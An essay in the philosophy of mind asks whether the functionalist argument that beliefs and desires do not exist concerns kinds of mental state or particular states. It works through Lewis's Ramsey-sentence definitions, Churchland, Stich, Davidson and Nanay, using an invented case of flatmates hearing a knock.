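# Does the functionalist argument against beliefs and desires concern types or tokens?

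## The argument, and what "type" and "token" mean here

In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. What the state is made of does not matter. Eliminativism about beliefs and desires is the view that there are none. Functionalists have mostly opposed eliminativism, but their account of belief can serve as a premise in an argument for it. If a belief is whatever has a certain causal role, and nothing has that role, then there are no beliefs.

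Anna hears a noise. She walks to her front door and looks through the peep-hole because she thinks that someone is knocking and wants to know who it is. *What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1993) uses this as an example of the explanations that normal adults give all the time and that hardly anyone disputes. Philosophers call Anna's belief and desire *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, the sort of thing that a "that" clause expresses. (She wants it to be the case that she knows who is there.) The explanation also relies on an unstated generalisation, roughly that people who want something, and think that some action will get it for them, tend to perform the action. *Folk psychology* is the usual name for the stock of such generalisations.

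### How a causal role can define a word

The standard method for turning these generalisations into definitions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) introduces it with a detective story. A detective tells the assembled household that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb, X gave Z a lead pipe, and the detective goes on to give many more such details. The listeners have never heard these names before and know only what is in the story about X, Y and Z, but they still understand it. The detective could have begun "There are three people such that ..." and used the letters as blanks, and the story would have explained just as much. This version, with blanks for the new names, is the story's *Ramsey sentence*, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

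Suppose the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things and that no other trio did. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The story specified three *roles*, and these three people are the *occupants*. If no trio did anything of the kind, the story is false and "X" names nobody. Lewis thinks the names would also refer to nobody if two different trios fitted the story, since nobody would then be *the* occupant of the role.

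Lewis proposes to treat everyday psychology as if someone had once introduced it in the same way, as a theory with new terms in it. Nobody did, as he says himself; the claim is only that words like "belief" mean what they would have meant if somebody had. The theory consists of platitudes, which everyone knows and everyone knows that everyone knows. Three will do as an illustration:

(a) If clear signs that p reach a person's eyes or ears, she tends to come to believe that p.

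(b) If a person believes that p, and believes that if p then q, she tends to believe that q.

(c) If a person desires that p, believes that doing A will bring it about that p, and can do A, she tends to do A unless she has a stronger conflicting desire.

Close relatives of (b) and (c) appear among the laws of folk psychology that Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, writes out in logical notation. Now strike out the mental words. Put X for believing and Y for desiring:

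(a′) If clear signs that p reach a person's eyes or ears, she tends to come to bear X to p.

(b′) If a person bears X to p, and bears X to the proposition that if p then q, she tends to bear X to q.

(c′) If a person bears Y to p, bears X to the proposition that doing A will bring it about that p, and can do A, she tends to do A, unless she bears Y more strongly to something that conflicts with it.

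Write T[X, Y] for these three sentences taken together. The Ramsey sentence is then

∃X ∃Y T[X, Y]

or in words, "there are two relations, X and Y, that fit the pattern". The definition adds uniqueness:

⟨belief, desire⟩ = the one pair ⟨X, Y⟩ such that T[X, Y].

No mental word remains on the right-hand side, so the definition is not circular, even though the role of belief involves desire and the role of desire involves belief. But a state cannot qualify as X on its own. A state of Anna's auditory system that registers the knock might satisfy (a′), but if it never combines with other states to yield conclusions or actions, it fails (b′) and (c′) and is not a belief. Lewis concludes that the mental terms "stand or fall together". Nothing in (a′) to (c′) concerns neurons. Lewis expected neuroscience to identify the states that fill these roles one day, and he allowed that they might differ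 between species, or even between people.

Three platitudes are too few. Suspecting that p satisfies (a′) to (c′) about as well as believing that p does, so we need further platitudes, about confidence or sincere assertion, to tell the two apart. Lewis wants to use all the platitudes, but his definition requires only that most of them be true. If nothing fits perfectly, a near enough fit will do.

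Functionalists disagree about where the defining generalisations should come from. In *commonsense functionalism*, which is Lewis's position, everyday psychology fixes the roles, while in *psychofunctionalism* scientific psychology does. Churchland finds the second idea, without the name, in the work of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom psychologists have to discover the best functional description of human beings. The choice affects how anyone could show that a role has no occupant. A commonsense functionalist would only need to find that the everyday platitudes are mostly and badly false. A psychofunctionalist could accept that finding and still believe the role is occupied, since people may have been wrong about belief as they were once wrong about light. A psychofunctionalist should worry if a finished psychology contains no state close enough to belief to be called "belief".

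### The functionalist argument

With roles in hand, the argument is short:

1. A belief is whatever has the belief role.
2. Nothing has the belief role.
3. So there are no beliefs.

The argument about desires is parallel. No single author gives the whole argument in this form. Lewis defended premise 1 and did not want to assert premise 2, though he accepted the conditional that joins them, that unless the platitudes are more or less true, the names of mental states name nothing. Churchland made the best-known case for premise 2. He agreed that laws give mental words their meaning but denied that the laws are true by definition. He also objected to functionalism as a defence of belief, because the same move could have rescued alchemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* notes that the two halves fit together well, since Lewis's method specifies what a state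 must do to be a belief and eliminativists predict that nothing will come close to doing it.

The argument needs Premise 1. Stich and Ravenscroft observe that eliminativists tend to make four claims: that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory, that the theory is seriously mistaken, that a mature science will not mention beliefs and desires, and that beliefs and desires do not exist. They find it unclear how the earlier claims lead to the last one, and they find few explicit arguments for those steps. People held mistaken theories of light for centuries, and nobody concluded that light did not exist. But if a belief is by definition the occupant of a role, and the theory that describes the role is wrong enough, it follows that there are no beliefs.

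Churchland's reasons for thinking the theory wrong are general. He argues that folk psychology leaves much unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, memory, how a fielder catches a ball on the run, and above all learning, since infants and animals learn before they have a rich set of propositional attitudes to learn with. He also says that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that over a longer period it has lost ground, since people once explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Finally, its categories are not integrated with the physical and biological sciences, which increasingly fit together into one account of what human beings are. He concludes that a theory in this condition is a serious candidate for elimination, but does not claim to have proved it false.

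The first two complaints are weaker than the third. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that a theory meant to explain actions need not explain sleep or ball-catching, and that cognitive psychologists have built detailed theories of memory and perception out of recognisably folk concepts. They also doubt that folk psychology has stagnated, since Europeans now explain conduct by circumstances where their ancestors would have cited character, and speak readily of unconscious motives. These replies seem right as far as they go, because a theory can be incomplete and slow to change without being false. Churchland relies mostly on the third complaint, that folk psychology is isolated from the other sciences, and the reply to it depends on the difference between types and tokens.

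Another objection denies that folk psychology is a theory that could be false. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that the platitudes may be only the conscious part of a larger body of knowledge that people use without being able to state it. If that knowledge consists of claims, some or all of them may be false. But if it consists entirely of rules for producing explanations and predictions, like a recipe, it can work badly but cannot be false, so an eliminativist who uses "folk psychology" to mean this knowledge has no false theory to point to. Bogdan (2015) goes further and treats commonsense psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular design of the mind. Either view would remove the usual support for premise 2, but neither shows that the premise is false.

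Other eliminativists argue for premise 2 without assessing folk psychology as a whole. Jenson (2015) holds that a theoretical entity does not exist if independent ways of detecting it give sufficiently different results. Jenson considers belief a strong candidate for elimination on this test, because the beliefs people report often differ from those their non-verbal behaviour indicates.

Stich's own earlier case concerns how people sort beliefs. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he argues that "Anna believes that someone is knocking" compares Anna with the speaker. It says that she is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would lie behind the speaker's own sincere utterance of "someone is knocking". This makes content a matter of resemblance to the speaker. As Stich summarises in *Replies to Critics*,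 he concluded that ascriptions of content are vague, shift with the context and vary with the observer, so a science that aims to explain behaviour should not classify mental states by their content. He has since withdrawn that conclusion. Several flourishing branches of psychology, including research on biases in judgement and on how children come to understand minds, appear to classify states by content, and he finds their success puzzling.

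Even in its strongest form, the 1983 argument is about classification. Stich recognised that it would take more to show that beliefs do not exist, because chairs and articles of clothing exist even though those categories are useless for science.

### Three things that "the attitude" can mean

Any word for a mental state can refer to a general type or to a particular token of that type. Words themselves can be counted in both ways. If "door" appears twice on a page, the page contains two tokens of one word type. Beliefs and desires need a further distinction because these attitudes have contents. People can share only the attitude, or both the attitude and its content.

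Suppose that Anna has a flatmate, Ben, who hears the same knock. Both think that someone is knocking, but only Ben thinks that the postman has come. The *attitude kind* is believing, whatever its content. Anna and Ben share it with anyone who believes anything. A *content type* is an attitude with a given content, such as believing that someone is knocking. Anna and Ben share that type, but only Ben has a second one, believing that the postman has come. An *attitude token* is one particular state of one subject at one time, such as Anna's state this evening, which began with the knock and will end when she sees an empty landing. Ben's corresponding state is a different token, and Anna will have a new one if there is another knock tomorrow. Leaving aside their other beliefs, Anna and Ben have one attitude kind, two content types and three attitude tokens between them.

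Lewis's method defines the attitude kind. In a footnote he considers the objection that there must be as many states of belief as there are propositions to believe. He answers that it is better to speak of a single state, belief, which relates people to propositions much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. So in T[X, Y], X stands for believing in general, and the letters p and q stand for the contents. Nothing in the formula stands for Anna's particular state this evening. The detective story can mislead here, because its X, Y and Z are particular people. Lewis says the method works as well for states and species as for individuals, but a reader who goes straight from Plum and Mustard to belief may not notice the change from looking for a particular thing to looking for a kind of thing.

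Stich's complaint instead concerns content types. On his analysis, a state counts as a belief because of its place in the mind's overall organisation. Perception and inference produce beliefs, which act together with desires to produce further desires and actions. Content settles only *which* belief it is. If content is vague and varies with the observer, there may be no firm answer to whether Anna and Ben are in the same belief state. But each may still be in some belief state, and a state in Anna may still have caused her to go to the door.

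### Two readings of the same premises

"Nothing has the belief role" can therefore mean that no kind of state has it, or that no particular state in anyone's head has it. Spelled out, the two versions of the argument are these:

| | Type reading | Token reading |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | If believing is a genuine kind of state, it is the kind that has the belief role. | A particular state is a belief only if it has the belief role. |
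| Premise 2 | No kind of state has the belief role. | No particular state in any subject has the belief role. |
| Conclusion | Believing is not a genuine kind of state. | No particular state is a belief. |

The token reading has the startling implication that nothing that went on in Anna between the knock and the peep-hole was a belief that someone was knocking. The type reading implies only that "believing" does not pick out a genuine kind to which her state, Ben's state and everyone else's belong.

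Eliminativists usually announce the startling conclusion that no one has beliefs or desires. Horgan and Woodward take Churchland and Stich to be attacking what they call the existential thesis of folk psychology, which is that everyday descriptions of people's beliefs and desires are generally true and that people really undergo the events described. But Churchland's reasons concern the generalisations of a theory and their fit with other theories, and Stich's concern a scheme of classification. To draw a conclusion about Anna's beliefs from such reasons, an eliminativist needs a principle that if a kind fails, its instances fail too. Lewis states one when he says that ascriptions of particular beliefs and desires to a person cannot be true unless there are such states as belief and desire, that is, unless something occupies the roles. Anyone who accepts this can infer from the absence of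 the kind that there are no tokens. But the principle follows from defining belief by a role, so a critic who doubts that definition has no reason to grant it.

The difference matters because a category can be unsuitable for science even though its members are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds. Botanists have no use for the category, since it depends on what gardeners dislike and cuts across the natural groupings of plants. But individual weeds exist, and a particular dandelion can crack a particular paving stone. Demons, by contrast, correspond to nothing in the modern understanding of mental disorder, so no particular demon ever existed to do anything. The philosopher William Ramsey proposes the term *kind dissolution* for rejecting a category while accepting that its members exist, and would keep the word "eliminativism" for cases like demons, where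 the members don't exist either.

Horgan and Woodward make the corresponding point about the mind in answer to Churchland's argument from isolation. They borrow Donald Davidson's position that every particular mental event is identical with some particular brain event, although no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. If Davidson is right, folk psychology may never reduce to neuroscience, but the particular beliefs and desires it posits may still exist, with all the causes and effects it attributes to them. The state that began in Anna with the knock could then have sent her to the peep-hole, even if neuroscientists never find a use for the word "belief".

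## What follows from each reading

If nothing in anyone's head has the belief role, then nobody believes anything. Believing might still be a legitimate kind, just as chemists can describe an element before anyone has made an atom of it. So the token conclusion does not entail the type conclusion. But a kind with no members can't help explain why Anna went to the door.

Eliminativists need the opposite inference, from kinds to particular states, because most of their evidence concerns kinds. An invented case shows how this inference can fail.

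### Four people and a knock

Suppose Carla and Dev are in the flat with Anna and Ben when the knock comes, and all four want to know who is there. Neuroscientists have found one state in each of them that might be the belief that someone is knocking, and sorted the four states into two neural kinds, P and Q. For simplicity, let the belief role consist of platitudes (a) and (c) alone. To fill it, a state must be caused by clear signs that someone is knocking and must be disposed to send its owner to the door, given the desire to know who is there.

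| | Neural kind | (a) Did the knock cause it? | (c) Would it send its owner to the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | P | yes | yes |
| Ben | P | yes | no |
| Carla | Q | yes | yes |
| Dev | Q | no | yes |

The neuroscientists test each kind as a whole. P does not have the belief role because half the P states have no tendency to lead to action, and Q does not have it because half the Q states arise without the knock. No neural kind has the role, so if neural kinds are the only candidates, premise 2 of the type reading is true.

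But Anna's state and Carla's both have the right cause and the right disposition, so premise 2 of the token reading is false. The argument that Anna has no belief because neither P nor Q is belief relies on facts about Ben and Dev rather than Anna. More evidence that P and Q are unreliable in other people would not show that Anna has no belief. The neuroscientists would have to show that her own state lacks the cause or the disposition.

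The inference in the other direction looks safer but may still fail. It is hard to see how a kind could have a role that none of its members has, but the platitudes only describe what *tends* to happen. Suppose we restore platitude (b), on which the state must combine with others to yield conclusions, and three people each have a state of kind P. One state fails only (a), another only (b), and the third only (c). Each platitude then holds for two of the three states, so P tends to satisfy all of them, although no single state does. (This cannot happen with only two platitudes, because if more than half the states satisfy each, at least one state satisfies both.) Whether P has the belief role in such a case depends on whether roles belong primarily to kinds or to particular states.

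### Which comes first

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) assigns causal roles to types. He grants that a type naturally gets its role from the causes and effects of its tokens, but he expects it to be difficult to rewrite roles so that they apply to tokens, because some of the relations in a role do not hold between tokens. For example, pain tends to prevent undivided attention to anything else. If a headache prevents Anna from concentrating on her book, there is no episode of concentration for the headache to be related to. Lewis thinks it better to treat prevention as a relation between types. This difficulty may not rule out token roles, since one can say of a particular headache that Anna would have concentrated without it.

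His better-known reason is the case of the madman. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis imagines a man who feels pain as other people do, but whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, the pain turns his mind to mathematics, and he has no wish to be rid of it. If every particular pain must have the usual causes and effects of pain, this man is not in pain. Lewis thinks he might be, because he might be in the same state that occupies the pain role in human beings generally. On Lewis's account, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in the state that occupies the pain role for the appropriate population. A population is more appropriate if it is ours, since the word "pain" is ours, if the creature belongs to it and is not exceptional in it, and if it is a natural kind such as a species. The madman is exceptional among human beings,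 but the other three considerations favour judging him as one.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the point to beliefs and desires. He had earlier asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what Karl believes, desires and means. He now calls that way of putting the problem "unduly individualistic". It would suit a unique being, but if Karl is human, what he believes depends partly on other humans.

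On this version of functionalism, a particular state is a belief because it belongs to a kind that typically has the right role. Neither P nor Q typically has that role among the four people in the flat, so none of them believes that someone is knocking, not even Anna. The inference that failed on the previous reading is therefore valid on this one.

Next, suppose that 96 more people hear the knock, and that each has a P state just like Anna's. P now has the role in this population. On the type reading, Ben believes that someone is knocking because he has a P state, even though that state would never lead him to the door. Carla does not believe it, because she has a Q state, even though that state does everything the platitudes describe. On the token reading, each particular state must have the role itself, so Carla believes that someone is knocking and Ben does not.

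The verdict on Carla is hard to accept, but Lewis can avoid it. In 1972 he already allowed that different states might occupy a role in different people, so Carla could count as a population of one. But if populations can be that small, evidence that human beings share no common belief state doesn't rule out that Anna has one kind of belief state and Carla another. An eliminativist would have to examine people one at a time, which is nearly as much work as the token reading requires.

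Lewis also warns against finding differences too readily. He describes two calculators that add in the same way, except that a switch is set so that one stores a carried digit in register A and the other in register B. He would say that in both machines the carrying role belongs to a state of whichever register the switch has selected, not that different states have the role in each. P and Q might be related in the same way, and a neuroscientist who described the brain more coarsely might find one kind where the table has two.

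Direct arguments from functionalism to eliminativism are hard to find in recent philosophy. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper, comes closest. It argues that Lewis's definitions settle whether an individual is in a given mental state mainly by what is normal in that individual's population, so anyone could be interpreted as having any internally consistent system of beliefs and desires.

We can illustrate the problem with the hundred people who heard the knock by defining a new state, P*. For everyone except Anna, to be in P* is to be in P. For Anna, it is to be in whatever state she is in when the building is silent. One exception in a hundred does not change what is typical, so P* seems to fill the belief role as well as P does. Anna believes that someone is knocking if P occupies the role, but not if P* does.

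The draft does not offer this as a reason to reject functionalism, and indeterminacy about what someone believes is not the same as an absence of beliefs. An argument for eliminativism based on it would use the token reading. It would also be unusual, because the role would still have occupants in the population, but nothing would settle which attitudes any particular person had. The natural reply is that P* is a gerrymandered grouping and that only natural groupings count as states. But then Anna has beliefs only if believing is, or corresponds to, a natural grouping, which eliminativists deny.

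### Role and occupant

Functionalists also disagree about what the word "belief" stands for. *Realizer functionalists* say it stands for the state that occupies the role, such as a neural state in human beings. *Role functionalists* say it stands for the property of being in some state or other that has the role. Anna and Carla can share this property although one has a P state and the other a Q state, just as two doors can both be locked although a bolt holds one and a magnet the other.

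Lewis sides with the realizer view, though he says he has no idea whether he is a functionalist, because people use the word for both views. He agrees that all people in pain have a property in common, but denies that "pain" names it, because he thinks pain causes things and this property does not. The state that occupies the pain role already does the causing, so crediting the shared property as well would count the same causes twice. He compares this to saying that meat fried in Footscray cooked because it had the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, which would be absurd.

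Elimination means something different on each view. For a realizer functionalist, belief is eliminated if nothing occupies the role. If one state occupies it in human beings and another in Martians, human belief and Martian belief remain, but the general type is eliminated because there is no single state that all believers share. A role functionalist can keep the general type in that case, because believers can share the role property while different states occupy the role. To eliminate belief as a role property, one would have to show that nobody has any state with the role, which is premise 2 of the token reading. The type reading can still trouble a role functionalist, because perhaps many creatures have the property but have so little else in common that studying some of them tells us nothing about the rest.

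The occupant may also be larger than the word "belief" suggests. Lewis compares two ways of recording that Collingwood, another suburb of Melbourne, is east of Fitzroy. If this is written in a list of sentences, someone can cut out a snippet with that information and no more. This is impossible with a map, because any piece that shows the two suburbs also shows something of their size, their shape and the border between them. If minds store information as maps do, Lewis says, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues. Anna would then have no separate state that was her belief that someone is knocking. Instead, one large state, which represents that someone is knocking and much else, would guide her to the door.

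Lewis thinks everyday psychology leaves open whether minds are like this. If they are, no state with a single content has the causal role that matters on the token reading, yet Anna still believes that someone is knocking. An eliminativist who searches her brain for that one belief and finds nothing has not shown that she lacks it. The eliminativist also has to consider her whole system of belief as a candidate.

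### Undemanding roles and the case of alchemy

Jackson and Pettit's *In defence of folk psychology* (1990) uses functionalism to argue that beliefs and desires very probably exist. As commonsense functionalists, they take the functional roles of beliefs and desires from our ordinary practice of moving back and forth between situations, behaviour and attitudes, and these roles do not require any particular mechanism in the brain. A completed neuroscience would explain all of our behaviour, and its explanation would include beliefs and desires rather than replace them. Jackson and Pettit agree with eliminativists that folk psychology is a theory and that it could have been false of us. It is false of the Taj Mahal, which therefore has no beliefs, but they say the evidence that people satisfy the theory is peculiarly strong.

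Jackson returned to the question of mechanism in 2005, in *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, his correspondence with Mason and Stich. People can tell where a sound comes from partly because their brains use the difference in phase between the signals at the two ears. But someone who says that a knock came from the left is not talking about phases. Jackson thinks talk about the mind works the same way, so we can say what someone believes without saying anything about the mechanism in her brain.

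The defence is strongest when it concerns particular people. We have all watched others notice things and act sensibly on what they noticed, which is good evidence that something in each of them roughly fits the platitudes. It is much weaker evidence that the same kind of thing fits them in everyone. In the flat, an observer who saw Anna and Carla walk to the door could not tell P from Q.

Churchland had attacked this style of defence nine years before, with a story about alchemy. On one version of alchemical theory, four spirits called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac gave inanimate substances their properties. Mercury, for instance, explained why metals are shiny and why they melt. The chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton displaced this theory. But suppose an alchemist had replied that "being ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. Anything is in that state if it is disposed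 to reflect light, to turn liquid under heat and to unite with other matter in the same state, whatever it is made of. Chemistry could then have described the materials that have these dispositions, but it could not have shown that alchemy was wrong. Churchland adds that the same trick could save phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released.

Churchland uses the story to argue that the functionalist defence would have protected any network of inner states in our folklore, however confused. He adds that the defence depends on the assumption that the folk categories pick out the important features that all cognitive systems share, which is the point in dispute. He does not object to functional description in general. He says the right theory of cognition may well be functional and still resemble folk psychology as little as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

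The story is more damaging on the type reading than on the token reading. Gold does reflect light and melt, so if "ensouled by mercury" means only that a thing has such dispositions, this ring and that coin are ensouled by mercury, and a chemist has no reason to deny it. The chemist does deny that shiny, meltable things form a kind with a single underlying nature. Churchland's own complaint, that the defence claims a "functional integrity" for groupings that lack any "natural integrity", is also about kinds. It applies to particular cases only if the old term meant more than the dispositions. "Ensouled by mercury" did, because it implied an immaterial spirit, and there was none in the ring. Whether Anna's beliefs are open to the same objection depends on what else "belief" implies besides the role that Jackson and Pettit describe.

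### When a theory fits badly

Lewis allowed for a poor fit from the start. In his detective story, the detective might say that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when Y really went at 11:37. Nobody fits the story exactly, but "Y" still names the person who comes near enough. In 1994 he applied this idea to the sort of example Churchland uses. Chemists who believed in phlogiston spoke of "dephlogisticated air", and Lewis thinks there may be no fact about whether they were referring to oxygen or to nothing. He thinks folk psychology is much closer to the truth than phlogiston theory. We can hold that some states deserve the name "belief" well enough, even if none deserves it perfectly. Lewis gives no exact standard for "well enough", and he thinks our use of the words leaves the boundary vague.

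He also changed his mind about roles with more than one occupant. In 1972 he was inclined to say that a name has no referent if two things occupy its role. By 1994 he thought it better to say, at least in some cases, that the name is ambiguous. The change matters to the functionalist argument. Suppose P and Q fit the belief role equally well. On the earlier view, "belief" would name nothing, and an eliminativist could conclude that nobody has beliefs. On the later view, there would be two sorts of belief, and Anna would still have some.

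Stich came to distrust the step from "nothing fits the theory" to "the term refers to nothing". In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he observes that this step depends on a theory of reference. If a theoretical term refers to whatever fits the theory, the terms of a badly mistaken theory refer to nothing. But if a word refers to whatever stood in the right causal relation to its early uses, people can be thoroughly mistaken about a thing and still talk about it, as the ancients did with the stars. Stich found no agreed account of what makes one theory of reference correct and another incorrect. In the 2005 letters, Mason and Stich recall his similar complaint that participants in the debate over whether the contents of thoughts are "in the head" had never said what makes a theory of content correct.

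Stich's doubt undermines the functionalist argument at premise 1, which is in effect the claim that "belief" refers to whatever fits the role. Someone with independent grounds for premise 1 can ignore the doubt, but anyone who shares it will not grant the premise without further argument. Jackson and Pettit's argument won't persuade them either, because it also starts from premise 1.

The philosopher William Lycan attacks the same step differently. He considers the most extreme form of eliminativism, the claim that no creature has ever had a belief, a desire or anything similar. He argues that no scientific result could establish this alone, because an eliminativist also needs the premise that nobody can believe anything without being in a certain type of state, one that science might fail to find. It may be true by definition that a person who believes that p is disposed, other things being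 equal, to assert that p, but science is very unlikely to discover that nobody has such dispositions. Science might discover that no brain state has the content that p, but it is not plausibly true by definition that a believer must have such a brain state, since philosophers who deny that beliefs are inner states are not contradicting themselves. Lycan concludes that everyday claims, such as that Granny wants a beer, will always be more credible than the philosophical premise an eliminativist would need to refute them.

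The dilemma works well against premises with a single condition, but less well against Lewis's definition, which requires a state that satisfies most of a large collection of platitudes. Science might be unable to refute any one platitude on its own, and it could still turn out that no state satisfies most of them together. Lycan would presumably answer that a definition with that consequence is less credible than the claim that Granny is thirsty.

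Lycan does leave room for a less extreme result. When physicists discovered that a granite boulder is nearly all empty space, people had to separate two senses of "solid". The boulder is not solid in the sense of being filled with matter, but it is solid in the sense that it is hard and nobody can put a hand through it. Lycan thinks that science might one day force a similar separation in the word "believe", between a superficial sense and one that commits the speaker to more about what goes on inside the believer, although no eliminativist argument has yet done so. Anna could then believe in the superficial sense that someone was knocking, even if nobody had ever believed anything in the other sense.

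## Whether a token can have a causal role when its type is undefined

Suppose neuroscientists have found the state in Anna that began with the knock, but do not know what kind of state it is. They could try to show that it caused her to walk to the door, work out what it would have done if, for instance, she had been hiding from a visitor, or define the kind it belongs to. In their answer to Churchland, Horgan and Woodward assume that the causal claims could be true even if nobody ever defined the kind scientifically.

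Showing that a state had one effect is much easier than showing that it had the belief role. A leg cramp might also get Anna out of her chair and walking down the hall, but a cramp is not a belief. A state with the belief role would also have kept her in her chair if she had wanted to avoid visitors, and would have led her to keep quiet if she had thought silence would make them leave. One walk to the door is not enough to establish this wider causal profile, which is needed to refute premise 2 of the token reading.

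We can describe a state's causal role without a separate definition of the state. For a functionalist, the definition depends on the role, because defining a kind of mental state means specifying its causal role. The definition alone does not show that any such state has ever caused anything.

It is harder to decide whether a state could cause something without belonging to a kind that explains why it had that effect.

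### Davidson's argument

Horgan and Woodward borrow the position from Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970). Davidson starts from three principles. The first is that some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair, meaning a law with no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause. The third is that there are no strict laws about mental kinds.

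The knock caused Anna to think that someone was knocking, so by the principle about laws, a strict law covers the knock and the thought. That law can't be that knocks cause thoughts about knocking, because this generalisation has exceptions, such as when the person is wearing headphones. The thought must therefore have some other property that a strict law mentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, Davidson concluded that this property is physical, because only the physical sciences can be expected to yield a closed system of strict laws. So Anna's thought is a physical event as well as a mental one. The same reasoning applies to every mental event that interacts with the physical world, though the physical property may differ each time.

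Davidson's argument that thoughts are physical is unusual because it needs no evidence of laws linking the mental and the physical, and it works only if there are no strict laws of that sort. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that other philosophers had asked for such evidence before they would identify the mental with the physical.

Davidson's argument is also weaker than its reputation suggests. If his principles are true, he shows that we can know a cause belongs to a type that matters without knowing what the type is, and that it need not be a mental type. He does not show that a token can be a cause without belonging to any such type, since the strict law applies to a physical type and Anna's thought belongs to it. Critics doubt that physics offers strict laws for everyday causes and effects, and that Davidson can say when two descriptions pick out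 the same event. Someone who shares these doubts cannot rely on Davidson's proof that thoughts are physical, but can still hold that a thought caused a walk even if psychology has no exceptionless laws.

Davidson's argument doesn't give Anna's thought a causal profile either. Its conclusion is that the thought is a physical event with causes and effects, which is also true of the cramp.

### The property that does the work

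Jaegwon Kim and others objected that events have their effects in virtue of their properties. Nanay (2009), in *The Properties of Singular Causation*, illustrates the problem with a singer called Ella, who shatters a glass by singing the word "shatter" three times at 80 decibels. The glass shatters because of the volume of her singing, not its meaning. Davidson later insisted that events have causal power however we describe them, and that properties, whether mental or physical, cause nothing. He remarked that naming the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause" did not change its consequences. Nanay replies that this leaves Davidson unable to explain why the volume mattered and the meaning did not.

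Anna's state has electrical properties and the property of being a belief that someone is knocking. If it moved her legs only because of its electrical properties, then the fact that it was a belief was as irrelevant to her walk as Ella's lyrics were to the glass. If a property is something that many things can share, then we already assign her state to a type when we say which property mattered.

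Kim also gave a more general argument that the mental property causes nothing. Suppose that it *supervenes* on a physical property, meaning that the mental property cannot change unless the physical one does. The argument relies on what List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, call an exclusion principle. By this principle, if the physical property is causally sufficient for Anna's walk, the mental property cannot cause the walk.

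One reply is that the word "property" is ambiguous. Nanay gives the example of two black cars whose colours nobody could tell apart. In one sense they share a property, blackness. In another sense each car has its own blackness, and crushing one car would destroy its blackness but not the other's. Philosophers call a property in this second sense a *trope*. Perhaps Anna's state caused her walk in virtue of a trope, a condition that belongs to her state alone. This trope could be both her state's particular instance of believing and a particular electrical condition, even if the type *believing* is not an electrical type.

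Critics have found a contradiction in this reply. Carla from the previous section also believes that someone is knocking, but has a Q state where Anna has a P state. Suppose that their two instances of believing are exactly alike. If each instance is the same thing as a neural trope, the two neural tropes must be exactly alike too. But they are not, because Anna's is a trope of a P state and Carla's is a trope of a Q state.

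The contradiction disappears if, as Nanay holds, two tropes can belong to one type without being exactly alike. He pictures tropes as points in a space, with similar ones close together, and types as regions whose boundaries we draw to suit our interests. Anna's trope and Carla's can then both fall in the region we call "believing" while lying some distance apart.

If this is right, the causing itself may need no more than a trope. But nobody could find out which trope was the cause by looking at one event. To learn that the volume broke the glass, someone has to sing other words at 80 decibels, and then sing "shatter" softly. These are comparisons between types of singing. Likewise, the neuroscientists can learn what Anna's state would do in other conditions only by looking at states that resemble it, in other people or in Anna at other times. To draw conclusions about her state this evening,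 they have to group these states in a *projectible* way, so that what they observe in some members supports predictions about others.

The grouping can be provisional, however, and it need not be the one that everyday psychology uses. The neuroscientists might start with "states with this pattern of firing", discover that half of those states never lead to action, and revise the grouping. They might also describe the states by the computations those states take part in. They could do all of this without asking whether the states are beliefs.

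An eliminativist might object that the scientists would then have found a cause of Anna's walk, but no *belief* that caused it. Premise 1 of the token reading makes this objection hard to defend. If a particular state is a belief because it has the belief role, then a state with that role is a belief even if the scientists who found it classified it as P. (As stated, the premise makes the role only necessary for being a belief, but a functionalist who says that a belief is *whatever* has the role accepts that it is sufficient too.) The objection is stronger on Lewis's version of functionalism, where one P state with the right causes and effects is not enough to give P the role.

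### Constellations and electrons

*Singularist Semirealism* (Nanay 2012) extends the picture of points and regions to science as a whole. Attributing a trope to a particular thing, such as this shade of grey to the Honda outside the house, is either right or wrong regardless of anyone's interests. But attributing a type, as in "Japanese cars are reliable", relies on a grouping that people have made, and Nanay thinks no mind-independent fact settles whether the attribution is correct. He compares tropes to stars and types to constellations. The distance between two stars doesn't depend on us, but people grouped certain stars together as Cassiopeia.

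Nanay finds some encouragement for this in the fact that scientists measure and manipulate particular instances, never types, and generalise afterwards. He also cites the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that the individuals in a population all differ and that averages are statistical abstractions from them. He admits that parts of theoretical physics may not fit, because their theories are not built from measurements.

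Nanay's view does not quite allow someone to keep attitude tokens while giving up attitude kinds. "Anna's state is a belief" attributes a type to a particular thing, so on this view there is a mind-independent fact about the state and its tropes, but none about whether the state is a belief. The view also offers little to an eliminativist. If believing fails to be a genuine kind only because all types are human groupings, then having a fever fails for the same reason, and nobody would deny on that basis that there are fevers.

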